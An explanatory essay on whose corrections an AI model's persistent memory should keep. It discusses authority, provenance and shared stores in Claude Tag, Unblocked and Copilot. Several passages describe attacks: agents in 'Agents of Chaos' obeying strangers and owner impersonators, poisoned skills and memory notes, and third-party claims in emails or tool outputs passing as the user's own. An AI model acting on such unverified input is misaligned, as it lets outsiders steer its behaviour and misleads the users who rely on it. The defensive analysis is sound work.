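# Whose corrections a deployed assistant should write into persistent memory

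## What a correction is and where an assistant can keep it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text in response to text. A model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so companies have added persistent memory. This covers anything learned in one conversation that changes later ones, whether the product stores it as text or in the model's numerical weights. A user who mentions on Monday that she is vegetarian can then get vegetarian recipes on Friday. Memory also lets users change the assistant. When someone points out a mistake, the assistant can discard the correction at the end of the conversation, keep it for that person, or apply it to everybody. The right choice depends on who made the correction, what it is about, and the grounds for it.

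A hypothetical software company has 40 people who share one assistant. The assistant drafts a schedule with a release on Wednesday, and Ana, the release manager, tells it that releases go out on Thursday. Ben, a new hire, later tells it they go out on Tuesday. Chloe asks for short answers. Then somebody forwards the assistant an email from a customer who says refunds are available for 90 days. Saving any of these messages would change how the assistant behaves later, and it is far from obvious which of them should change its behavior for all 40 people.

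### What counts as a correction

A correction is a user's statement or signal that something the assistant said, did or treats as true should be different, so it needs a target. The target of Ana's message was the Wednesday in the draft, and Ben's message had a target if the assistant had just told him Thursday. The email is an odder case, because no user has claimed anything about refunds, and whoever forwarded it may only have wanted help with a polite reply.

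A one-off request applies only to the task at hand. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants APA citations for one report and later prepares an unrelated one. A complaint expresses displeasure, often at something other than the assistant ("this release process is a mess"). A thumbs-down on an answer is a correction, but it doesn't show what the answer should have been. A new instruction covers something that had not come up before, such as where to post the changelog from now on. It can deserve saving as much as a correction, but a correction also implies that an existing habit or note is wrong, so the assistant has something to replace as well as add.

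These distinctions are less clear in live conversation. *Decision Context* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents' behaviour, gives the example of a user who remarks in passing that the agent should "include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts". The remark sounds like an afterthought but may be a standing rule. *MindMemOS* (2026), a design for a memory layer, separates explicit feedback, which a user addresses to the memory, from implicit feedback, which is addressed to the assistant in the middle of a task. People often correct the task without mentioning memory, and those corrections are easily lost when the session ends.

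Not every correction should be kept. *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, treats "I usually spend forty dollars" as a lasting fact and "only sixty tonight" as applying only to that evening's snacks. The second statement corrects the assistant's assumption about the budget, but the assistant should discard it by morning.

### Four kinds

Corrections differ in what they are about. A preference about oneself concerns how the assistant should serve the speaker, like Chloe's wish for short answers. A fact about the world is true or false whoever states it, as when a developer tells the assistant that Python 3.9 no longer receives security updates. A fact or convention of a group, such as the company's release day or refund period, holds because the group has made it so. A rule for the assistant's conduct tells it how to act. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example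 "clean temporary files before finishing".

The kinds of correction matter because each is checked against a different source. Only Chloe can confirm whether she likes short answers. Python's support schedule is public. The release day is in the company's calendar, or possibly known only to Ana. Li and colleagues similarly note that an outside source can settle a restaurant's opening hours but only the user can settle their preferred meeting time, although both mention a time.

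Wording is a poor guide to whether a correction is a personal preference, a convention or a rule for conduct. The remark about the USD symbol is a personal preference if it comes from someone formatting her own reports, and a convention if the whole finance team writes amounts that way. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of its 2026 memory redesign, lists "I'm vegetarian" and "don't bring up Stan again" together as preferences, although the remark about Stan is a rule for conduct. Grouping them does little harm while both notes affect one person, but it would matter much more in a memory that 40 people share.

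### Places to keep it

Where the assistant keeps a correction decides its reach, meaning the set of people whose later conversations it changes.

| Place | Whose later conversations change | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Nobody's | Anyone who can read the conversation |
| Personal note | One user's | That user, if the product shows the note |
| Shared note | Everyone's in the group | Members or administrators, depending on the product |
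| Reusable procedure file | Those of everyone whose assistant loads the file | Anyone with access to the file |
| Per-user adapter | One user's | Nobody can read it as text; its operator can test its effects |
| Weights everyone uses | Every user's | Nobody can read them as text; users and developers can test the model's behaviour |

A personal store holds notes for one person, and a shared store holds notes for a group. Workplace products such as Claude Tag, Unblocked and GitHub Copilot offer some form of shared store. An assistant that keeps "Prefers short answers" in Chloe's personal store will shorten only her answers, but if it saves the note in the shared store without her name, it will shorten everyone's.

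A procedure file contains written steps that the assistant loads for a particular task, such as preparing a release. Gemini has a version called skills, which users manage on a separate page, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). An error in such a file can do more damage than the same error in a note. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, argues that a poisoned skill is far more dangerous than a poisoned fact, because running the skill has consequences in the world. If Ben's mistaken Tuesday is in a note, a colleague gets a wrong answer and may catch it, but if it is in the release procedure, the software may ship on that day.

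Corrections stored in a model's weights are harder to check than written notes. A per-user adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train on one person's data and load alongside the unchanged model. An adapter could shorten Chloe's answers without a note, but she would have no sentence to read or delete. When a company trains the shared model on user feedback, the change is just as hard to check and affects everyone who uses the model. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left a setting on. By default, it does not train on content from business workspaces. A correction may therefore end up in the shared weights, which the user cannot read, as well as in a note she can see.

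### From a remark to the model's input

A text note changes nothing until software has extracted it, stored it, retrieved it and put it in front of the model.

Extraction means picking the remark out of the conversation. In *CarryOn* (2026), a system for robot assistants, the planning model can record an explicit preference immediately, and after each plan finishes, a background summarizer searches the recent conversation for lasting facts. Both routes need a filter. The rules in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, admit most kinds of note only if the user stated or confirmed the content, the note is about the right subject, recalling it would change future answers, and the assistant could not easily look it up elsewhere. A single complaint or purchase does not show that a preference is lasting. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) also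 instructs the model to lean towards keeping notes when the memory has plenty of room. An assistant could therefore presumably save a remark for a new user that it would reject if the memory were full.

Filters miss some mistakes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant made a suggestion and the user, without accepting or rejecting it, changed the subject and asked when her passport would expire. LangMem, a memory tool, stored the suggestion as the user's own preference.

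Next the software writes a record, which can be a single line, though a line alone loses a lot. *Jarvis* gives each personal fact a validity period and a link to any record it replaces, and only an explicit correction can replace a saved record. *Voice Agents* (2026) recommends that any important entry keep whose it is, where it came from, when, and how it has changed since, because summarizing can obscure these details. A note's provenance is the record of who or what it came from, and how. If the company's assistant keeps provenance, it has the note "Ben, in his first week, said that releases go out on Tuesday" instead of just "Releases go out on Tuesday".

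Retrieval determines which stored notes the assistant sees. A small store can be included in full, and *CarryOn* includes the user's memory in the planner's input on every request. Larger stores need selection, typically by comparing the wording or meaning of each note with the new message. *Jarvis* loads the personal profile into every decision but fetches older facts and task records only on demand, keeping at most three of twelve candidates. A stored note has no effect if it isn't retrieved. In another case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, the memory system A-Mem had correctly stored both a suggestion and the user's response but failed to retrieve them, so the agent could not tell whether the user had ever agreed.

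Finally, the software adds the chosen notes to the model's input, next to the user's message, without changing the model's weights. The model processes the note afresh each time and can fail to act on it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 29 preference checks drawn from real corrections to coding agents. Averaged over six models, agents met 31.6% of the checks with no rules and 42.5% when Mem0, a memory system, retrieved past corrections. They met 55.0% when the full list of rules was pasted into the input, and 70.1% when each rule came with a stated scope and software checked the agent's work against it. The test covered only 19 tasks, but the gaps are wide, and a saved correction seems to remind the model of a preference without ensuring that it complies.

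### ChatGPT and Gemini in 2026

ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, was a list of notes that the assistant wrote during conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which draws on past chats without being asked. The current version began rolling out in June 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). It builds a description of the user from many chats and updates it over time, so after the trip the memory reads "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

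On the old list, a user could find a wrong line and delete it. The redesign gives her a memory summary, where she can type a correction or highlight a passage and correct it. But OpenAI describes the summary as a high-level view that may omit details, and the sources sometimes shown under an answer may also be incomplete, so a wrong belief can affect answers without appearing anywhere she would think to look. Some users can switch back to the list.

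Gemini's memory summary arrived in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts details into categories such as relationships, work and interests, with controls to edit or remove them and a history of changes. Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the US, though Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. Gemini also draws on connected apps, so an entry may come from something the user never typed to it. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes mentioning two cats in an Afrikaans conversation, finding them in the summary in English, and typing a request to remove them. Gemini could then no longer give the number of cats, but it retained the fact that Ellis had changed something about them.

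Users ask for very few of these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from donated user histories and found that users had explicitly requested only 4%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that more than 95% of entries were saved automatically. Both teams searched for trigger words such as "remember", so the figures measure whether users asked for an entry to be saved, not whether they supplied its content. Someone who types "no, I'm vegetarian" has corrected the assistant but is counted as not having asked. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. Both data sets predate the June 2026 redesign, which relies even less on explicit requests.

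### Two ways to be wrong

An assistant can save something it should have ignored, which Li and colleagues call over-memory, or fail to save something it should have kept, which they call under-memory. They gave models a candidate note and a later situation, and asked whether to save the note, use it once, check an outside source or ask the user. Saving was the right choice for 18 of the 70 test items. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a short written policy, wrongly saved one item and missed two of the 18. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model working from bare definitions, missed none and wrongly saved 17. When the same model had to choose a tool instead of a label, it wrongly saved four and missed 15. The prompts also differed, so the output format may not fully explain the change, but a model can evidently shift from one error to the other without anyone intending it.

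When two choices seem equally good, the benchmark's rules call for the weaker commitment, because a wrong note can distort later behaviour, while an unnecessary question is at least visible. Li and colleagues assumed that a wrong note does more harm and did not measure it. The assumption seems right for a shared store. If the assistant ignores Ana, she has to repeat herself, and someone may plan around the wrong day in the meantime. If it saves Ben's Tuesday for everyone, 39 other people get Tuesday, and most of them won't know it came from Ben. If it saves the 90 days, it in effect lets a customer set the company's refund policy.

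Over-saving happens in personal stores too. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory recorded temporary symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits. Even an accurate note can do harm if a model applies it too broadly. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested stored preferences like Chloe's. The Gemini model in the study left out decision-critical information in 16% of cases without such a note and 64% with one. Chloe asked for short answers, but she probably still wants to know that Thursday's release will delete customer data.

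## Which corrections a person is entitled to make

Chloe can ask for short answers without giving a reason or getting Ana's approval. She has authority over this choice, meaning she may make it whether or not she chooses well. Ben has no authority over the release day, even if Tuesday turns out to be better.

Authority like Chloe's suggests a simple argument for saving what people tell an assistant:

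- People may decide how an assistant serves them.
- A note in someone's personal store affects only that person.
- So the assistant should save that person's corrections in the personal store.

The argument works when a person asks for short answers. But its premises cover only decisions about service, while its conclusion covers every correction a person might make. The claim that a personal note affects only one person is also weaker than it looks. A false medical belief, a note about a colleague, a family login and a work account are all hard cases for it.

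### Testing the case for personal control

Suppose a user tells the assistant that antibiotics cure colds and that it should stop contradicting her. The claim is false, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't act on viruses, but she is entitled to a say in how the assistant talks to her. The assistant could truthfully save that she doesn't want unprompted reminders about antibiotics and that she believes they help her. It shouldn't save "antibiotics cure colds" as a fact to reason from, because her authority over the conversation doesn't extend to what antibiotics do. A false note could also harm others, since she may later ask what to give her son. If she asks outright whether to take some leftover pills, her earlier request is a poor reason to withhold the correction.

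Unblocked, an assistant that answers questions from a company's code, documents and chat, has a similar limit. According to Unblocked's *Personal Memories*, a personal note can change the tone and length of answers and the documents the assistant relies on, but it never overrides information in the connected sources. Letting users choose the documents, however, can also let them change the facts in an answer. The company gives a sensible example, in which a user tells the assistant not to treat auto-generated drafts as ground truth. But someone who could exclude a health service's website in the same way would reinstate her belief about antibiotics as a preference about sources. Preferences about sources therefore need a check that formatting preferences, such as a preference for tables, do not.

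A note about somebody else can affect a person who never talks to the assistant. If Chloe tells her assistant that Ben misses deadlines, the note changes only her conversations, so its reach is one person. But when she asks for help deciding who should lead a project, the note can affect Ben, who has never seen it. That doesn't make the note illegitimate, since people hold private opinions of their colleagues and an assistant that refused to remember any of them would be of little use. The effect on Ben is, however, a reason to save "Chloe said in May that Ben misses deadlines" rather than "Ben is unreliable".

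In a family, several people may share one account. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah et al., 2026), a Microsoft design for memory shared by many users, gives the usual rule for private notes: a user may see a note if it is public or if that user owns it. This rule works only if each user is one person. When two parents and a teenager use the same login, the software treats them as one owner, though each believes the memory is personal. The father's "I'm vegetarian" changes his daughter's recipes, and she may come across a health question her mother asked. Separate profiles would fix this, provided the assistant can tell who is typing.

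People may decide how an assistant serves them, but at work the employer has a say too. GitHub, which stores code for many companies, sells a coding assistant called Copilot that remembers individual preferences. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026) gives as examples communication style, tools and conventions for using git, the software that records changes to code. Git conventions are awkward to treat as personal preferences because a developer who likes terse descriptions of her changes leaves them in the project's history, where her colleagues have to read them. Copilot's automated code review ignores personal preferences, which seems right for a check that the whole team relies on.

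An employee also has limited control over these personal notes. The memory policy is off until an administrator enables it. After that she can opt out, and she can view and delete her own preferences. Administrators can also export and delete them, so she doesn't control whether her employer reads them. An export might include direct quotations from her. GitHub assigns ownership of the notes to the organization that pays for her licence, and Copilot retrieves them only while she is working under that licence, so she can't use them at a new job.

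A user with her own account may decide matters such as format, language and which topics to avoid in her own conversations, within any limits the operator has set, and the assistant should save her choices without asking for evidence. It can also save her claims about the world or other people in her memory store, but it should attribute them to her.

### The right to correct data about oneself

European law contains a right with a similar basis. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a person require the controller to correct inaccurate personal data about her without undue delay. The controller is, roughly, the organization that decides why and how to process the data. She can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of her own. She has these rights because the data are about her, regardless of her seniority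 or how often she has been right before.

A person has the right to have inaccurate data corrected, but not to have the controller record whatever they say. *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, illustrates the difference. Hungary granted refugee status in 2014 to VP, an Iranian national who relied on their transgender identity and on medical certificates that gave their gender identity as male. The asylum authority nevertheless registered VP as female, and it refused VP's 2022 request for a correction because VP had not proved that they had undergone surgery. The court held that the authority must correct the entry if it is inaccurate. The authority may reasonably ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but it may never demand proof of surgery.

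Accuracy also depends on what the data are for. In its press release *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that if the register existed to identify people, the entry would appear to refer to VP's lived gender identity, not the one assigned at birth. It added that a medical certificate could be enough evidence.

*Deldits* was about a public register, so applying it to an assistant's memory is an inference, though Article 16 itself is not limited to registers. Suppose an assistant wrongly records that Chloe is diabetic because she once asked for a recipe for a diabetic uncle. She is entitled to have that corrected, and since the note is for choosing her recipes, there seems to be little reason to require more than her word.

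Ben might have a claim against Chloe's note about his deadlines, although he would first have to find out that it exists. The claim might fail because the note is partly an opinion, and *The right to rectification*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, points out that Irish law balances this right against freedom of expression. If the company's assistant has stored "Ben, in his first week, said that releases go out on Tuesday" and Ben has worked there for a year, he can have "first week" corrected. Article 16 gives nobody a right over the release day, because it is not personal data.

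### When the note reaches other people

The premise that a note affects only its author is false by definition in a shared store. Chloe's authority over the answers she gets doesn't extend to the answers Ana gets, and 40 people's authority over themselves, even combined, doesn't give anyone authority over the release day.

A defender of personal control might reply that everyone in the group can change the note, so Ben wrongs nobody by changing it. That may be a good way for a group to run its memory, but it is a new argument, and it assumes that colleagues will notice a wrong note and know they can fix it. Someone who asks the assistant for the release day and gets Tuesday has no particular reason to doubt the answer.

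In *AIM*, Johnson and colleagues let only the user who created a note in shared memory update or delete it, even when everyone can read it. This rule would stop Ben from replacing Ana's Thursday with Tuesday, but if Ben had written the note, Ana couldn't correct it either. Presumably she could only add a second note beside his.

The software also has to decide which store a correction belongs in. *AIM* leaves this to a language model, which is instructed to treat team meetings and deadlines as public and personal preferences as private. On a benchmark of 672 simulated interactions among 93 users, the model chose the right label 96.0% of the time. It did much worse at choosing what to do with the memory (create a note, update one and so on), scoring 58.8% on the strict measure. One wrong label in 25 is still a lot when a mistake can show a private remark to a whole company. Copilot instead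 shows the user, when it asks permission to save a note, whether the note will be visible only to her or to every contributor. It has done so since May 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

Adding a note to a shared store requires more justification than its author's word. Claude Tag relies on group membership, Unblocked mainly on evidence, and Copilot on a permission plus evidence from the code.

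### Anyone in the channel

Claude Tag is Anthropic's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat service that divides conversations into channels. According to Anthropic, anyone in a channel can ask Claude there to save, read out or change that channel's notes. An Owner, a senior administrator of the customer's Claude account, can also open the memory files and edit them directly. The permissions table in Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, from July 2026, shows that owners, administrators and ordinary members can all write channel memory.

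Claude doesn't organize these notes by person. It also keeps workspace notes, which it can add to from any public channel and reads in every channel, including private ones. A convention that five people agree on in a small public channel can therefore change Claude's answers across the company. But Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* states that what Claude learns in a private channel never appears in the wider workspace.

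"Anyone" can include outsiders. By default, Claude doesn't respond in channels that contain guests or are shared with another company. If an administrator allows it to respond there, Claude will read and change the channel's notes at the request of anyone it answers, including guests and the other company's staff, according to Anthropic. It won't read or save workspace notes in those channels. The rules were stricter in July, when Claude Tag didn't operate in channels shared with another company and no setting could change that.

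A company that wants more control can use channel instructions, a separate text that takes precedence over memory. Anthropic notes that members of the company's Claude organization can edit these too, unless an administrator has restricted editing. So the company can record the release day where Ben can't change it, but someone has to think of this before the wrong note causes trouble.

Open editing is easiest to defend when people can see who changed what. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit and keeps a public history of every change. Claude Tag's record is less complete. Owners can review the memory files, and people in the channel can scroll back through the conversation, but Anthropic states that there is no log of every task and who requested it. Companies on the Enterprise plan can check session transcripts for who requested a change if they have enabled the necessary interface.

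### Whatever the sources support

Unblocked also lets anyone in the organization correct a shared memory, but it checks the correction. When a user replies that an answer is out of date, or gives it a thumbs-down with a correction, the software searches the company's connected sources. If they confirm the correction, it saves it as a fact. If it can't check, perhaps because people settled the matter in a meeting, it saves the correction with the user's name. Later answers that use the saved correction link to the original conversation so readers can judge it themselves.

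The assistant learns shared memories only from conversations that the whole organization can already read, not from direct messages or private channels, even when a correction made there would help everyone. It also won't turn a fact about one person into a rule for the group. The company's example is "Alex prefers short answers", which belongs in Alex's personal store. Users can also limit a shared note, for instance to a single product, so that defining "workspace" for that product doesn't change its meaning elsewhere.

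The check can fail in the very situations the feature is for. Unblocked advertises shared memories as a remedy for outdated documents, such as a runbook that still describes the old process "and will for months". But that runbook is also one of the sources the software checks memories against. Unblocked treats memories as strong hints and, when a memory and a source disagree, goes with whichever has better support. That seems sensible, but a language model then has to choose between a knowledgeable employee's correction and an official-looking page, and it could choose the page.

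Attribution helps less than it might because a new correction replaces any existing note on the same subject, to avoid near-duplicates. If no source mentions the release day, neither Ana's statement nor Ben's can be checked, and Ben's later one could replace hers, though the reader would at least see his name on it.

### Contributors with write access

Copilot keeps shared notes about a code repository, such as its build commands and naming conventions. It creates them only in response to actions by users who have memory enabled and write access, meaning permission to change the code. Other users with access to memory in that repository then benefit from the notes. Removing a note requires more authority than prompting one. If a contributor asks the agent to forget something, the request counts only as a downvote, according to VS Code's documentation. Permanent deletion requires administrative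 access to the repository and removes the note for everyone.

Assistants often save notes that nobody dictated. In an example from GitHub, Copilot reviews an experienced developer's change, finds the same version number updated in three files, and records that the version numbers must match. When a newcomer later changes only one of the files, Copilot can point out the other two. The write-access rule controls whose work Copilot may learn from, which is a little different from controlling whose statements it accepts.

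Each shared note cites specific places in the code. Before using a note, an agent looks up those places in the current version. If the code contradicts the note, Copilot's instructions encourage the agent to store a corrected one. This check matters because Copilot can also learn from proposed changes that the team closed without accepting.

Notes also expire. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that they expired automatically after 28 days. Under the current documentation, only notes that go unused for 28 days expire, and successful use can restart that period. Expiry therefore removes mistaken notes that agents no longer use, but a note they keep checking and using can stay.

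GitHub tested the citation check by planting notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent places in it. GitHub reports that in every test case the agents checked the citations, found the contradiction and updated the note, but it doesn't give the number of cases. This is a good result for falsehoods that can be refuted by checking the code, as all the planted notes could be. The test didn't cover false claims about things outside the code, or bad conventions that the code does follow.

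GitHub also ran randomized comparisons with developers. Teams accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on Copilot's review comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. These figures come from GitHub and concern its own product. They suggest that the memory as a whole is useful, and the seven-point gain in accepted changes is substantial. They can't show how much the write-access rule contributes, because both comparisons tested memory against no memory, not against a version that learned from everybody.

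### The four messages under each rule

Applied to the company of 40, the published rules would probably work out like this:

| Message | Claude Tag | Unblocked | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: releases go out on Thursday | Claude can save it, and anyone in the channel can change it | Becomes a fact if the calendar agrees, otherwise a statement with Ana's name | Lasts only if something in the code supports it, such as a scheduled release job |
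| Ben: releases go out on Tuesday | Can replace Ana's note | Loses to a connected calendar; without one, may replace Ana's note under Ben's name | Fails the check if the code schedules Thursday |
| Chloe: short answers | Affects the whole channel if Claude saves it as a channel rule; stays with her in a direct message | Goes in her personal store and works only in private chats | Becomes a personal preference that only her sessions use |
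| Customer's email: refunds for 90 days | Claude can save it if anyone in the channel asks | Nobody has corrected an answer; if someone does, the refund policy decides | Fails the check unless the code contains a 90-day limit |

Unblocked handles Chloe's request most cautiously. It switches off personal memories in shared conversations, so she still gets long answers whenever she asks a question in a public channel. In Claude Tag, the outcome depends on how she phrases the request. If she writes "Remember for this channel: keep answers short," she is requesting short answers for everyone there, which she may not have intended.

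The customer's email is harmless under all three rules if the person who forwarded it only wanted help with a reply and Claude, which can save details unprompted, doesn't save this one. The risk in Claude Tag is greater if the company has switched Claude on in a channel it shares with that customer. The customer could then ask Claude directly to note that refunds are available for 90 days. The note would stay in that channel, but that is where staff would answer the customer's questions about refunds.

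Of the three rules, only Copilot's permission rule gives some people more say than others over what goes into shared memory, and it wouldn't favor Ana over Ben. If Ben is a developer, he probably got write access in his first week, while a release manager who doesn't write code may have none. Ana's job gives her authority over the release day, but under these rules she gets her way only if the calendar is connected, the code contains the schedule, or an administrator has put Thursday into instructions that Ben can't edit.

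## How an assistant tells who has authority to correct it

If a company wants Ana to make the final decision on release days, its assistant's memory has to record that she has this authority and which messages actually came from her. The wording of a message is poor evidence of either, and the memory software often discards better evidence when it writes a note.

### Being in charge and being right

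Reliability is the probability that a source's claim on a given kind of question is true. Authority and reliability often go together, since people who run something usually know a lot about it, but a source can easily have one without the other.

Suppose that when Ana moves the release from Wednesday to Thursday, she explains that the company's payment provider blocks changes on Wednesdays. In fact the provider blocks them on Fridays. Thursday is still the release day because the choice is hers, even if her reason is wrong. But her statement about the provider is a factual claim, and her job doesn't make it more likely to be true. If the assistant saves everything she said as settled, a colleague who asks whether it's safe to change the payment settings on a Friday will get the wrong answer. It would do better to save the decision under her name and check the claim against the provider's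 documentation. If the claim is false, the assistant should tell Ana, since she may want to reconsider Thursday.

The customer who emailed about refunds could be right and still lack the authority to correct the assistant. Suppose the company's website does promise refunds for 90 days, and the assistant has been telling staff 30. The customer has found a real error but can't set the company's refund period, so the assistant should treat the email as a reason to check the website or ask whoever is responsible for refunds. It should then save what it finds with that source attached.

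A memory system that treats authority and accuracy as the same thing gets both cases wrong. It accepts Ana's claim about the provider because she is the release manager, and it lets the customer set policy because the email turned out to be accurate.

### How hard each signal is to fake

The assistant can't see who is typing. It has the text of a message and whatever the surrounding software supplies about the sender, and some of these signals are much harder to forge than others.

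| Signal | What faking it takes | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated account with an assigned role | A stolen login, or a mistake by an administrator | Which account sent the message and what job the company has given its holder |
| Channel membership | An invitation, or a member's login | That somebody let this account in |
| Claimed title | One sentence | Nothing, until the assistant checks it |
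| Confident tone | No effort | Nothing |
| Text in a document or tool result | Getting any text in front of the assistant, for instance by emailing an employee | That somebody with access to the source wrote it |

Even the best of these has gaps. An account identifies a login, which a family may share, and a company directory can be out of date. A role also has to cover the subject of the correction. From the title "release manager", the software can infer that Ana probably decides the release day, but not whether she has authority over refunds.

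Claude Tag relies on channel membership, and how reliable that signal is depends on who can invite people to the channel. A claimed title is weak evidence of authority because the people with the most reason to claim one falsely can easily do so. Tone is, if anything, weaker evidence, because someone without authority may well be more confident than the person who has it.

Text inside a document usually ranks last because its writer needs no account and doesn't have to be in the conversation. But the rank depends on who can edit the document. If only Ana can edit the release calendar, an entry there is almost as good as a message from her account, because forging it would take her login.

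### Agents that obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) showed what can happen when an agent gets these signals wrong. They set up six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own email account, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. Every agent had an owner, who configured it and controlled its permissions, and anyone else who talked to it was a non-owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

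Of the eleven failures that Shapira and colleagues wrote up, one involved agents following instructions from non-owners, and another involved people posing as an agent's owner. The researchers warn that "Displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority", which is the difference between the first and third rows of the table. A displayed name is only a claimed title, even when the chat software supplies it.

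The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that stores an agent's memories and operating instructions in files the agent can rewrite during a conversation. So an agent that obeys a stranger once may keep behaving differently towards its owner after the stranger has left.

The study shows that capable models with lasting memory can mistake a non-owner for someone entitled to instruct them, but it doesn't report how often this happens. The researchers were looking for failures, and the agents had unusually free access to their machines. The team also recorded attempts that didn't work, including a manipulation attempt that an agent rejected.

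### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

Both companies publish a document on how their models should behave, and both documents deal with whose instructions count.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction an authority level, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the levels from highest to lowest as OpenAI's platform rules, the developer who builds a product on the model, the user, and guidelines, which are defaults that are easily overridden. By default, the model should ignore instructions in untrusted data. The first version, from 2024, already treated instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information rather than commands, as Mowshowitz reported at the time in *On OpenAI's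 Model Spec*.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which it sets out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged that the hierarchy "remains fundamentally unchanged". The new version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk.

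The current version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude dates from January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* names three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. Principals are the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, as The Decoder explains. If an employee pastes a customer's email into the conversation, the customer is not a principal.

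These rankings handle the email well. Whoever forwarded it has a user's authority, but forwarding a message doesn't endorse its contents, so the 90 days in it have no authority of their own. The rankings help Ana much less, because they rank people by their role in the software, and she and Ben are both users. Under the February 2025 version, when two instructions at the same level conflict, an explicit one overrides an implicit one, and otherwise the later one applies. This makes sense when one person changes her mind, but with two colleagues it would let Ben set the release day if he spoke last.

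The company can fix this by moving the question up a level. As the developer or operator, it can instruct the assistant that only the release manager sets the release day, and have its software tell the model which account is hers. That instruction outranks anything Ben types. (It doesn't help when two people both have authority over the same matter, which is a harder problem.)

The October 2026 Model Spec also has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how past conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows of a user's history, but it shouldn't overgeneralize from it, override the details of the current request or give away private information. On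 this account, a memory is evidence of what a user wants, but the user's current request takes precedence. If Chloe requests a full report, the assistant shouldn't shorten it because of the note about short answers.

OpenAI states that models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. Even a model that follows the ranking perfectly needs notes that record their source. If the store contains only "Releases go out on Tuesday", the model has no way to determine whether the line came from Ana, Ben or an email.

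### How a note loses its source

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, use the term "authority collapse" for what happens when the software that writes a note keeps the claim but drops its source. The note then authorizes more than its source could. This can happen even when the claim is true and nobody is attacking the system.

The AuthMem-Bench benchmark measures this with pairs of conversations that differ only in who made a claim. In one pair, a user asks an airline's assistant about the cancellation policy. In the first conversation, she adds that her home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, she doesn't mention a city, but the policy lookup tool returns a line stating that, according to a third-party report, her home city is Asterhaven. A careless memory writer produces the same note from both: "The user's home city is Asterhaven." Later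 she asks for something that depends on her home city without naming it. The assistant should act on the note if she stated the city herself, but not if the claim came from the tool.

The team started from 50 customer-service conversations about airlines, shops and telephone companies. They inserted seven kinds of claim into each, which made 350 pairs. Some are outside reports that could turn into facts about the user, as with Asterhaven. In others, an external procedure could become a standing rule, an available option could become the user's intention, or a suggestion from the assistant could become the user's decision. This last kind can occur without any outside source, when the assistant proposes something and the user never answers.

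#### Three labels

The benchmark gives each claim one of three labels for what the assistant may later do with it:

- *Authorized*: the note may stand as the user's own fact, preference, decision or instruction.
- *Attested*: a trusted source has asserted it, but that alone doesn't show what the user wants. A calendar can attest that Tuesday at three is free without showing that anyone means to book it.
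- *Unendorsed*: the assistant may keep it as background, but can't take a protected action on the strength of it unless the user approves.

The labels don't rank claims by truth. An unendorsed claim can be perfectly correct, as the customer's 90 days might be.

The benchmark assigns these labels by source alone: user statements are authorized, assistant statements are attested, and tool outputs are unendorsed. Zhan and colleagues treat this as a policy that each deployment can change, and a company could reasonably give its own release calendar a better label than a web page. A shared store would need a larger change, because the benchmark has only one user per conversation, and under its rule Ben's Tuesday would be authorized as soon as he typed it.

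#### Leaving a claim out is not the same as keeping its source

The first test tried seven sets of memory-writing instructions on each of seven models. Most of the sets were adapted from real products such as Mem0, LangMem and Letta. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model wrote at least some notes with more authority than their source had.

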